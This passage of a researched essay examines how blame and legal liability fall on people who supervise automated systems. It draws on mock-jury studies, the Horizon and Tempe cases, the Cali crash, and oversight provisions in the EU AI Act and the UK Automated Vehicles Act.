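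This was good news for anyone worried that lawsuits would stop doctors using AI, but it is less encouraging for a doctor who thinks the AI is wrong, because overriding it counts against the doctor in both halves of the table.

Later research covered radiologists and cases where the AI was right. In a trial led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. AZmed, which sells radiology software, gives the percentages who found the radiologist liable.

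| What the AI did | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in each row, but the rows differed in whether there was a correct machine answer to compare it with. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes Bernstein's warning that missing something the AI finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it "with no AI in the first place". Buying an AI system can therefore increase the blame a radiologist faces, even if it doesn't change their own accuracy.

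Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. When the AI found a brain bleed that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants held the radiologist liable, compared with 48.8% of those told that half of the AI's alarms were false. When both missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong cut the share from a half to a third (Brown University, 2025).

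The first of these reductions may not be fair. If half of an AI's alarms are real, each one means a 50% chance of a brain bleed, which is an excellent reason to look at the scan again. Participants may have heard "50% false" and concluded that the AI was no better than a coin toss. If bleeds are rare, though, the AI is far more informative than a coin toss, which would flag half of all healthy patients.

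In March 2026, *Nature Health* published a follow-up by researchers from Brown, Penn State and Seton Hall. According to Penn State, it studied how AI's place in the doctor's workflow affects liability. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) summarises the scenario. A radiologist checks a brain scan of a patient with a suspected stroke and misses a bleed that the AI has flagged. The patient then receives a clot-dissolving drug, which worsens the bleeding and causes permanent injury. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that when the radiologist had read the scan once, 75% of participants found them at fault, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice.

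Both radiologists disagreed with a correct alarm, and both patients suffered the same injury. The second reading made one radiologist look more careful, and participants gave that radiologist credit for it. This suggests that mock jurors consider signs that a person took the decision seriously, as well as whether the person disagreed with the machine.

### Drivers who share control with a car

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020) describes fatal crashes in cars with two drivers. The primary driver steers, and the secondary driver watches and intervenes if necessary. Either can be a person or a machine.

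In a "bad intervention", the primary driver is on a safe course and the secondary driver swerves into a pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the primary driver is heading for a pedestrian and the secondary driver does nothing. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, both on 100-point scales.

After a bad intervention, participants blamed whichever driver had swerved, and it made little difference whether that driver was a person or a machine. But after a missed intervention, where both drivers had made a mistake, participants blamed the person more than the machine.

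| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human, in points out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1: short descriptions | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2: short descriptions | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3: a choice between killing one pedestrian and five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4: realistic news articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5: the same articles, nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The effect is statistically reliable in every study, but its size varies. The last row matters most for predicting what the public will think, and the effect there is very small, at 2.6 points out of 100. Awad and Levine warn that juries may be too lenient on car manufacturers. The first two studies support that warning much more strongly than the fifth does.

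A second result may matter more to manufacturers. In Study 2, a machine that drove alone and hit the pedestrian scored 75.6 for blame. The machine's score fell to 59.5 when a person was supposed to be watching it, although it had behaved in the same way.

When people assign blame for a crash, they seem to give too little weight to whether the supervisor could have prevented it. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants rated how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were, and whether the driver could have taken control successfully. According to the abstract reproduced by PAVE, a group that promotes public education about automated vehicles, participants recognised that automation had reduced the driver's ability to avoid the crash but still blamed the driver most. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the blame side of Woods's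 double-bind.

The supervisory role itself seems to attract blame. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants judged the supervisor of a supervised AI system or robot more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. That is reasonable if the first supervisor had more control, but unfair if only the job title differed.

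More recent work suggests that people don't generally favour machines when assigning blame. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 participants. The studies used stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a person and a machine each acted autonomously and neither supervised the other. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, and it made no difference whether that was the person or the machine. In the third study, blaming one more went with blaming the other less.

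Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) had earlier found, in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, that people blamed an automated car more than a human driver when each was driving alone. Together with Awad and Levine's results, this suggests that the arrangement of the work affects blame more than any general leniency towards machines does. People are willing to blame a machine that acts by itself, but are more lenient when a person was supposed to be watching it. However, the studies used different stories and samples, so testing this explanation still requires an experiment that changes only the supervisor's role.

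### When deferring is the safer choice

A person can be blamed for overriding a machine or for following it. Comparing someone who wrongly overrides one with someone who wrongly follows it helps show which attracts more blame.

Awad and Levine's stories allow this comparison for a person supervising an automated car. The following estimates of blame come from adding up the effects in their statistical analysis.

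| Study | Supervisor swerves when the car was right | Supervisor does nothing when the car was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 85 | 76 |
| 2 | 82 | 68 |
| 3 (one pedestrian or five) | 38 | 41 |

In the first two studies, a wrong override is worse for the supervisor than doing nothing, though doing nothing is also bad. If these numbers were penalties, the override threshold from Woods's argument would be 53% in Study 1 and 55% in Study 2, so a supervisor who thought the car was 52% likely to be wrong would do better to leave it alone. This slight incentive to defer disappears in the third study, where somebody dies whatever the supervisor does.

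Awad and Levine suggest that drivers might learn not to correct a machine's mistake, so that the blame falls on the machine. Their results give only limited support for that strategy, because participants blamed passive supervisors heavily.

In the radiology trial, 72.9% of participants found the radiologist liable for overriding a correct AI alarm, and 50.0% did so for accepting a wrong all-clear. These figures are for different kinds of output, so they don't establish the stronger incentive to agree with the AI that they seem to show. A radiologist looking at an alarm also needs to know the liability risk of accepting a false one, which the comparison doesn't include.

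Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of jurors would find a radiologist liable for acting on a false alarm, perhaps because the patient had an unnecessary test. If we treat these percentages as penalties, the radiologist should override an alarm only if it is more than 88% likely to be false (72.9 / 82.9). Now suppose the AI gives an all-clear, the radiologist suspects a bleed, and reporting a bleed that isn't there carries the same 10% risk. The radiologist should then overrule the AI if it is more than about 17% likely to be wrong (10 / 60).

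So radiologists have an incentive to report disease whenever they or the machine detect any sign of it, not simply to agree with the machine. For a brain bleed, patients may want this. For a condition where further tests are dangerous or treatment is harmful, the same incentive could hurt people, and a study of missed diagnoses would not include the radiologist who overrode a false alarm to protect a patient.

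Telling jurors about the AI's false alarms barely changes this calculation. At 48.8% liability, the threshold falls only from 88% to 83%. A second reading has a similarly small effect if it only makes the radiologist look more careful. Reducing liability from 75% to 53% lowers the threshold from 88% to 84%.

*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* reports a study of a drone strike that could stop a terrorist attack but might kill a child. Participants held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it, even though cancelling spared the child. Artificial agents received similar blame for either choice. If operators expect that reaction, they have a reason to let a strike go ahead even when nobody has ordered them to trust the machine.

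Nobody in these experiments faced a lawsuit, a disciplinary hearing or the loss of a licence. The percentages reflect the opinions of individuals who read a short scenario. A real jury hears both sides' experts and has to reach a decision together, so a result of 72.9% among readers does not mean a 72.9% chance of losing a case. Awad and Levine point out that research comparing imagined and real moral situations finds larger differences in how people act than in how they judge others. That makes the blame ratings more credible than a survey of what doctors or drivers say they would do.

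The weakest part of the argument is still the claim that blame changes how people act. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) predicts that liability will influence whether doctors follow AI advice, which tools hospitals install and which ones developers build. For that to happen, doctors have to know roughly what jurors think, and they may guess wrong. A radiologist who believes that any disagreement with the AI would be impossible to defend in court will defer to it more than actual verdicts justify, while one who has never thought about liability won't be affected by it.

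A second reading could still change what radiologists do, because it can make them more certain that an alarm is false, as well as giving them a better defence. After one look at a scan, a radiologist might think an alarm is 70% likely to be false, which is well below the threshold for overriding it. A careful second look might raise that to 95%, which would be good reason to override the alarm even with the penalties unchanged, provided the hospital allows time for the second look.

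## Field studies, accident investigations and court cases

When a worker wrongly trusts or overrides a machine, their employer can dismiss them, a regulator can fine them and a court can imprison them. Field studies and records of real failures show how people behave when they face these penalties, and who is penalised when the machine was at fault.

### Between the procedure and the job

*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) defines the double-bind as being responsible for an outcome while lacking the authority to take the actions one thinks necessary. This is broader than the 1985 version, when Woods named the double-bind, because a written procedure can put someone in this position as easily as a computer can.

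In 1993, Larry Hirschhorn described a nuclear power plant whose managers demanded "verbatim compliance" with every written procedure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had encouraged utilities to write detailed procedures after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, but this plant's procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory, and workers met situations that nobody had foreseen. Workers were held responsible for the bad result if they followed a bad procedure, and for the departure if they didn't follow it. Waiting for formal permission to depart from a procedure each time would have slowed the plant substantially.

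"Authority" here means permission, which the workers lacked. They presumably had the skill and the tools, since they got the work done by quietly departing from the written rules. Woods's doctor has permission but lacks the means to use it. A better display would help the doctor but not the plant worker, who needs a manager to change the rule.

Hirschhorn called the workers' solution a "covert work system". One worker described it as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". The plant had an official channel for correcting procedures, but it was slow and cumbersome. Woods and colleagues do not find this surprising, because managers who granted changes freely might have seemed to undermine their own policy. The covert system also put the workers at risk. The paperwork normally showed full compliance, but after an accident an investigator could find a violation that had been routine for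 years. The workers were licensed professionals, and the regulator could fine them personally.

The other case in *Behind Human Error* is Roth, Bennett and Woods's study of technicians using an expert system. Woods and colleagues report that diagnosis under the program's control was brittle when a case had complications, such as a mistake in carrying out an instruction or a bug in the program.

They also add a third way for the person to be wrong. Someone may rightly suspect the machine's answer, reject it, and then fail to solve the problem alone. The earlier calculation of when overriding is worthwhile left this out, because it assumed that rejecting a wrong answer costs nothing. Let q be the chance that the person's own attempt fails, and C the cost if it does. Overriding is then the cheaper choice when

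p > B / (A + B − qC),

where, as before, p is the chance that the machine is wrong, A the cost of accepting a wrong answer and B the cost of overriding a correct one. With A at 20 and B at 1, the threshold was about 5%. If the person's own attempt fails half the time and a failure also costs 20, the threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9%. Losing the skill to do the job unaided therefore makes people more inclined to accept the machine's answer, even if they can still recognise a bad one.

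Earlier studies of nuclear plant operators in simulated and real emergencies found that some kept following written instructions by rote after the situation had changed. Others saw correctly that the standard response would not work but adapted it badly, for instance by missing a side effect. If an employer punishes both errors, operators risk punishment whether they follow the instructions or adapt them.

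Longer instructions are a limited remedy. Woods and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment by Smith and Goodman in which people who assembled an electrical circuit from a list of steps alone made more errors than those whose instructions also explained how the device worked. Adding text for rare situations can also make the instructions for ordinary ones harder to follow.

Woods and colleagues call the evidence on splitting responsibility from authority "limited but consistent". They summarise two investigations of the double-bind itself, one of them from Woods's own research group, and neither shows how common the problem is. The nuclear study adds to the 1985 argument a response that Woods had not predicted. The workers followed some instructions, departed from others and hid the departures.

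An organisation can also teach its people which mistake to prefer without writing anything down. In 1987 the US frigate *Stark* did not defend itself against an Iraqi aircraft, which hit it with missiles. The Navy reprimanded the captain, who retired. A year later the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Its captain kept his command and later received a medal. Woods and colleagues think this difference in treatment sent other commanders a very clear message. They offer no evidence that commanders then fired more readily, but a commander who compared the two cases would see failing to fire as the worse mistake for his own career.

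### Caseworkers who could overrule a score

Public agencies have run decision tools that staff could formally override, and some have left a count of how often staff did so.

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. A clerk asked each person a fixed set of questions, entered the answers and received a profile, which the clerk could change. Clerks changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. Researchers at the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, said clerks rarely did so because they had little time to consider each case, feared repercussions from their supervisors and believed the computer was objective.

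A low override rate does not by itself show that people deferred too much. The operator at the Israeli dairy should obey every alert, because false alerts are so rare. But nobody had shown that the Polish profiles were right more than 99% of the time, and two of the clerks' reasons for accepting them, time and fear, were unrelated to accuracy. The override rate may also understate the clerks' influence, because a clerk could change the result by recording an answer differently, which would be a milder kind of covert work system.

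Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in 2016 for calls about suspected child neglect or abuse. The tool uses government records to give each referral a score from 1 to 20, and a call screener recommends whether to investigate. The county investigated referrals with the highest scores by default, unless a supervisor approved an exception. In 2022 the Associated Press reported research from Carnegie Mellon University in which workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time.

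The Polish rate counts formal changes to a category, while the American rate compares a yes-or-no decision with a score on a 20-point scale, so the researchers had to decide which scores counted as a recommendation. But this difference in method probably doesn't fully explain the gap between one case in 170 and one in three.

One difference is that the Allegheny screeners had heard or read the allegation itself, which the score did not take into account. They therefore had their own evidence, as the students did in Douer and Meyer's experiments. Carnegie Mellon researchers Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues found that screeners tried to assess the whole situation and correct for what they saw as the tool's limitations. The researchers estimated that the score alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whom the county investigated, compared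 with the 9-point gap that the screeners' decisions produced. The county objected that the comparison was hypothetical, because it never relies on the tool alone to decide.

A smaller gap does not prove that each override was right. Better evidence came from a software fault that made the tool display some miscalculated scores for a time. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied the affected calls in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, so they must have noticed that the score did not fit the case. This shows that they could filter out at least some of the tool's errors in real cases.

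### Horizon and the subpostmasters

Around September 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, a computer system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, in branches across the UK. Subpostmasters run most of these branches under contract. They or their assistants entered each sale, and Horizon worked out how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the branch held less, it had a shortfall.

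The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that bugs in the first two versions of Horizon sometimes created losses and gains that were "illusory rather than real". It found that some Fujitsu employees knew this before the system went into use, and that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known it. Yet the Post Office maintained "the fiction" that Horizon's "data was always accurate".

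Subpostmasters held the branch contracts and were accountable under them. The older contracts required them to make good losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error. The Post Office treated this as covering any shortfall they could not explain, but the High Court rejected that reading in 2019. Some accountability was reasonable, because subpostmasters chose their assistants, held the keys and could stop cash going missing. They had no such control over the software that calculated how much cash there should be.

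If a subpostmaster counts £8,000 in cash and Horizon shows £10,000, an assistant may have stolen £2,000, someone may have entered a deposit twice, or the software may have duplicated a transaction. The subpostmaster can see the difference but needs the records behind the total to judge its cause. The High Court found in 2019 that Horizon gave subpostmasters only limited means to investigate. Fujitsu staff could also alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing.

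Subpostmasters also had no good way to stop the process. At the end of each accounting period, Horizon let them pay the shortfall or accept it as a debt, but not dispute it. They could ring a helpline, but the branch could not start the next period with the difference unresolved. Those who paid lost their own money, and those who refused risked losing their contracts. Some declared cash they did not have, to keep the branch open while they looked for the error, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting, a risk the doctor in Woods's example did not face when rejecting a recommendation.

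Between 2000 and 2013, the Post Office itself investigated and prosecuted cases in England and Wales in which it was also the supposed victim. It used Horizon's figures as evidence that money was missing. Courts at the time presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. Defendants therefore needed evidence of a fault, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of it.

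According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, the authorities wrongly prosecuted and convicted around 1,000 subpostmasters. The number of convictions is probably somewhat lower, because Williams estimates that courts acquitted about 7.5% of those prosecuted. Some subpostmasters went to prison and others went bankrupt. The inquiry found that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and that there was a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what had happened to them.

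Complaints began almost as soon as branches had the system. Individual complaints achieved little, because each subpostmaster saw only one unexplained total. Complainants finally succeeded by suing together. There were about 555 claimants, and in 2019 the High Court accepted their main contentions. Courts and then Parliament overturned the subpostmasters' convictions.

The number of people affected is still growing. In July 2025 the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry put the number of eligible claimants at about 10,000. By 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. That averages about £124,000 each, though some claims are for tens of pounds and others are for the consequences of wrongful imprisonment. Because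 records are missing, the Post Office and the government told some claimants that they had too little evidence for even a fixed payment, which Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* puts at £75,000. Ministers have now promised these claimants an independent review.

The people on the other side of the contract have faced much less. The law bars the inquiry from ruling on anyone's civil or criminal liability. *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) announced in July 2026 that the remaining five volumes of the report would appear together and were "still some months away". Williams had sent warning letters to the people he criticises in two of them. *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* (Rowe) reports that at the end of November 2026 the police were concentrating on 15 suspects and had interviewed 12 of them under caution. They were still preparing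 files for prosecutors 27 years after Horizon reached its first branches.

### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed her bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a summary by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, which was driving at the time. The system's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel.

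The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Smart Cities Dive reports that the software kept changing its classification of her. According to *Blind Spot*, a secondary account of the crash, it discarded its record of her earlier movements each time. It therefore never determined that she was walking into the car's path. The table combines the two accounts, and its distances assume a steady speed of 40 miles per hour.

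| Time before impact | Distance from Herzberg | What the system did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 seconds | 100 metres | Detected her, but not as a pedestrian |
| 1.5 seconds | 27 metres | Planned to steer around what it took to be a stationary object |
| 1.2 seconds | 21 metres | Recognised that a collision was imminent |
| 0.2 seconds | 4 metres | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

Uber had deliberately programmed the one-second pause before the alert so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. The company had also disabled the system's emergency steering and braking because they behaved erratically, according to *Blind Spot*, and Volvo's own automatic emergency brake was off whenever Uber's computer was driving. KPBS (2019), a US broadcaster, reports that the NTSB concluded the braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision.

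If the car had braked hard 1.2 seconds before impact, it would not quite have stopped, but it would have hit Herzberg more slowly. A car at 40 miles per hour needs about 23 metres to stop if it slows by 7 metres per second every second, and this one had 21. It would have hit her at about 10 miles per hour if the brakes had worked at full force at once, or at about 27 if they had taken half a second to start. These figures are rough, but they show how much Uber's design left to the operator.

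The operator was accountable for catching the system's mistakes, since Uber relied on an attentive person to intervene. She could have returned the car to manual driving by turning the wheel, pressing either pedal or pushing a button. The alert gave her a fifth of a second, which is too short for anyone to see a hazard and brake, so her only real means of detecting the problem was to watch the road.

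The NTSB found from the interior camera that she was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, according to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video. Her lawyers later said she had only been listening to it and was reading work messages on another phone.

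A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react at that speed travels 27 metres before braking and another 23 metres while stopping. An operator who noticed Herzberg about three seconds before impact could therefore have stopped in time. The NTSB likewise concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The operator only needed to see a person in the road, and could have done so without understanding the software or deciding whether its classification was right.

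Yet Uber had made it more likely that she would stop watching the road. Her job was the boring kind of monitoring that Bainbridge had described. Less than five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, according to Fortune, while companies such as General Motors' Cruise kept two. A second person could have taken on some of the work and noticed a colleague looking at a phone. Uber's test unit also had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

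The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the full accident report, named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed three failures by Uber as contributing factors: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency. The board traced all three to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

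Only one of these parties faced criminal charges. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber settled privately with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is the company's own claim about a crash it had already studied. If the claim is right, Uber could have developed a far more dependable way to prevent the death than an operator's attention before it put the cars on public roads.

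### Cali

In 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. A controller had offered the crew a more direct approach, and they accepted it with little time to prepare. The approach chart marked a radio beacon near Cali with the letter R, but entering R in the flight management computer brought up a different beacon, near Bogotá. A pilot selected it, and the autopilot turned the aircraft towards the mountains.

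Johnson concludes that the pilots "abrogated their responsibility for flight safety", because of either competing demands or false trust in the automation. The word "abrogated" suggests that they chose to give up the duty, whereas competing demands suggest that they still accepted it but ran out of time to carry it out. Johnson also describes the crash as an example of a wider fault in function allocation, in which the computer manages the route but the crew must still check it against the terrain, and nothing in the division of work makes that duty clear.

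The crew at Cali could have climbed, asked for more time or gone back to navigating by the radio beacons, and the Colombian investigators criticised them for not breaking off the approach. The map display would have shown them the turn but not the mountains. Cali was a mismatch, because the computer flew the route and the pilots were held responsible for it, but it is doubtful whether it was a double-bind.

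A US jury divided the fault in 2000, assigning 75% to American Airlines, which was legally responsible for its pilots, 17% to Jeppesen, which supplied the navigation data, and 8% to Honeywell, which made the computer. The percentages are one jury's judgement, not a measurement like the ResQu model's, but they show that a court can find both a crew and its suppliers at fault.

### The moral crumple zone

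The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person who had limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Its main examples are Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Elish argues that nobody has to plan this. The way an organisation divides the work and the way journalists report the accident can direct attention to the nearest person.

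The term combines a claim about control with a claim about blame, and either can be true without the other.

| Case | Could the person detect, judge and stop the fault? | Who bore the penalties? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear plant workers | Often yes, but managers forbade them to depart from the procedure | Workers could face personal fines |
| Horizon | They could detect a shortfall, but had little means to judge it and none to stop it | Subpostmasters, through debts, dismissal and prison; the government later paid compensation |
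| Tempe | Yes, by watching the road and braking | The operator, by criminal conviction; Uber paid a settlement |
| Cali | Probably, given more time | The pilots died; a jury divided the fault among three companies |

Horizon meets both conditions, although Elish's term is almost too mild for it. She describes blame that settles on the nearest person because of how a system is structured, whereas the Post Office actively pursued subpostmasters while some of its staff knew, or should have known, that the figures could be wrong. An accident normally involves a real loss for which someone must answer, but the Post Office held many subpostmasters responsible for money that had never gone missing.

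The Tempe crash does not meet the first condition. The operator had several seconds, a clear task and a working brake, and calling her a crumple zone would hide that she did not use them. In the experiments on blame, observers gave too little weight to whether a supervisor could have intervened. The Tempe operator could have, and much of the blame she received was therefore fair.

The second condition is separate, and here the term does describe something real. Uber chose the one-second pause, disabled the emergency braking and removed the second operator, and it had months to reconsider. The operator's lapse lasted seconds, but only she got a criminal record. Either an attentive operator or a better system would probably have prevented the death, so her fault does not reduce the company's. Blaming a distracted operator shields her employer only if people treat blame as a fixed quantity,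 so that more for one means less for the other.

Arizona's governor did, however, suspend Uber's tests, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. If the operator was a crumple zone, she did more to protect the company from prosecution than to protect the reputation of its cars.

The cases also call for different remedies. Subpostmasters needed access to the transaction records and someone independent to investigate disputes. For the Tempe operator, a second person in the car, or a camera that warned her when she looked away for too long, would have addressed the problem of inattention. More data about the software would have helped her little.

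### Hindsight and the missing cases

People who read about Tempe already know that a pedestrian will appear, and Woods and Cook describe in *Perspectives on Human Error* how knowing the outcome distorts judgement. In a 1991 study by Caplan, Posner and Cheney, anaesthesiologists judged descriptions of the same care with different outcomes. They consistently rated the care substandard when the patient did badly and acceptable when the outcome was neutral. Other experiments found that people who know an outcome overestimate how much those involved could have foreseen, even after being warned about this effect.

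Hindsight distorts some evidence more than other evidence. It can easily bias a judgement about whether the Cali crew should have realised that the computer had selected the wrong beacon, because that depends on what they could have known. The Tempe video is less susceptible because it shows where the operator was looking, regardless of what happened next. But hindsight can easily bias a judgement of how serious her lapse was, since the same glance at a phone would have drawn a reprimand at most if Herzberg had crossed a minute later.

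Accident and court records also leave out the days that ended without an accident. Woods and Cook describe a 1947 study by Fitts and Jones of why military pilots misread instruments and operated the wrong controls. Such mistakes were relatively common, especially under pressure, but pilots often caught them in time, and most led to disaster only when combined with something else. Crash reports alone would not have shown the mistakes that pilots caught.

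Every case here lacks a count of comparable events that ended without harm. Nobody knows how many Horizon branches balanced correctly, how many test drivers looked at their phones and arrived safely, or how many crews noticed a wrong waypoint and corrected it. If all five crashes in a fleet involved an operator looking at a phone, phones might be very dangerous, or nearly every operator might look at one on nearly every trip. Telling which is true would require a record of how often operators looked at phones on trips without a crash. Uber had cameras inside its cars, so it could have counted this before the fatal crash.

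## Laws and design methods that try to keep the two together

Lawmakers and designers can address the gap between authority and responsibility before an accident happens by giving the accountable person the means to judge and stop the machine, or by making someone else accountable. A rule that does neither only determines who must answer for the result.

The US rule on the pilot in command applies whether a person or an autopilot is flying. The EU AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use in hiring. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act regulates self-driving cars.

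| Law | Does it supply resources? | Does it move accountability? | Whom does it name? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US pilot rule | Permission only | No | The pilot in command |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, in general terms | Partly, because organisations must answer for how they equip overseers | The system's developer and the organisation using it |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Yes, including a warning and time to take over | Yes, while the car drives itself | A company |

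### The pilot in command

The eCFR rule gives the pilot in command both responsibility and final authority. A companion rule for airlines (GPO, 2013) also gives the pilot "full control and authority" over the other crew members.

In both rules, authority means permission. Neither specifies what the pilot must be able to see or how much warning they must get. The pilot in Johnson's simulation who did not notice the computer's limit on the rate of descent would still be responsible for missing an altitude restriction. Separate certification rules cover cockpit equipment, so US aviation law as a whole gives pilots more support than this rule alone.

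Permission to depart from a rule is still worth having. It lets a pilot in an emergency act immediately and explain the decision afterwards. The nuclear plant workers Hirschhorn described had no such permission.

### What the EU requires for human overseers

The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it. The main design requirement, in *Article 14* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), is that people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Recital 73, an explanatory passage (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), adds that some systems should have built-in constraints they cannot override.

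*Article 14* is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance from a camera image. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each would catch 80% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 96%. But two people who trust the same score will tend to make the same mistakes, so the benefit could be much smaller. EU or national law can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where applying it would be disproportionate.

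The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This is close to Johnson's definition of authority, because permission alone would not satisfy it. But the article doesn't specify how much support is necessary, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. If one overseer has eight hours to review 300 job applications that a program has scored, that leaves 96 seconds for each, and the article gives no figure for judging whether this is enough.

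Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. This awareness could help the Polish clerks who almost never changed a profile, but it might have made Douer and Meyer's students perform worse, because they already overrode the strong aid too often. Overseers need to know how often the machine is wrong and in which cases, which is more useful than a general warning.

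Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Such logs could have helped the subpostmasters, although the article does not require the deployer to show them to the overseer.

These duties make organisations accountable for how they equip overseers, but do not settle who answers for a wrong decision. An employer could still discipline an overseer for missing an error. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised an earlier draft for placing little emphasis on overseers' responsibilities. Article 26 as adopted lists what overseers need, but still does not list their personal duties.

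Organisations may also comply only on paper. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often assume an organisational chart satisfies Article 26. A chart identifies the overseer but doesn't show whether they can do the job. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites Ben Green's 2022 comparison of 41 government oversight policies with research on how people use computers. Green concluded that people generally could not perform the functions these policies gave them, and that the institution using the system should have to show that its overseers can.

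None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. According to the National Law Review, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed the start for those uses to 2 December 2027. Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI built into regulated products. The amended text, reproduced in *Obligations of providers and deployers*, still requires competence, training, authority and support.

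### Who answers when a car drives itself

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car that needs a person to watch it is not self-driving. A vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". It must also be acceptably safe, and the government must write its safety principles with the aim that self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Uber car in Tempe would not have qualified, because it relied on an operator to watch the road.

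The person in the driving seat of a qualifying car is the "user-in-charge". Under Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, this person generally commits no offence through the way the car drives, such as running a red light, while its self-driving feature is on.

A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", has general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to meet the self-driving standard. It must have a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to do this. If the car breaks a traffic law, the government can suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation, but the company does not automatically become guilty of the driving offence in the user's place. A car without a user-in-charge would need a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems.

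The user keeps the duties they can still perform. They must be fit and qualified to drive, and they are responsible for unpaid tolls and for where they leave the car. They also lose their immunity if they deliberately tamper with the car to make it drive itself where it isn't authorised to.

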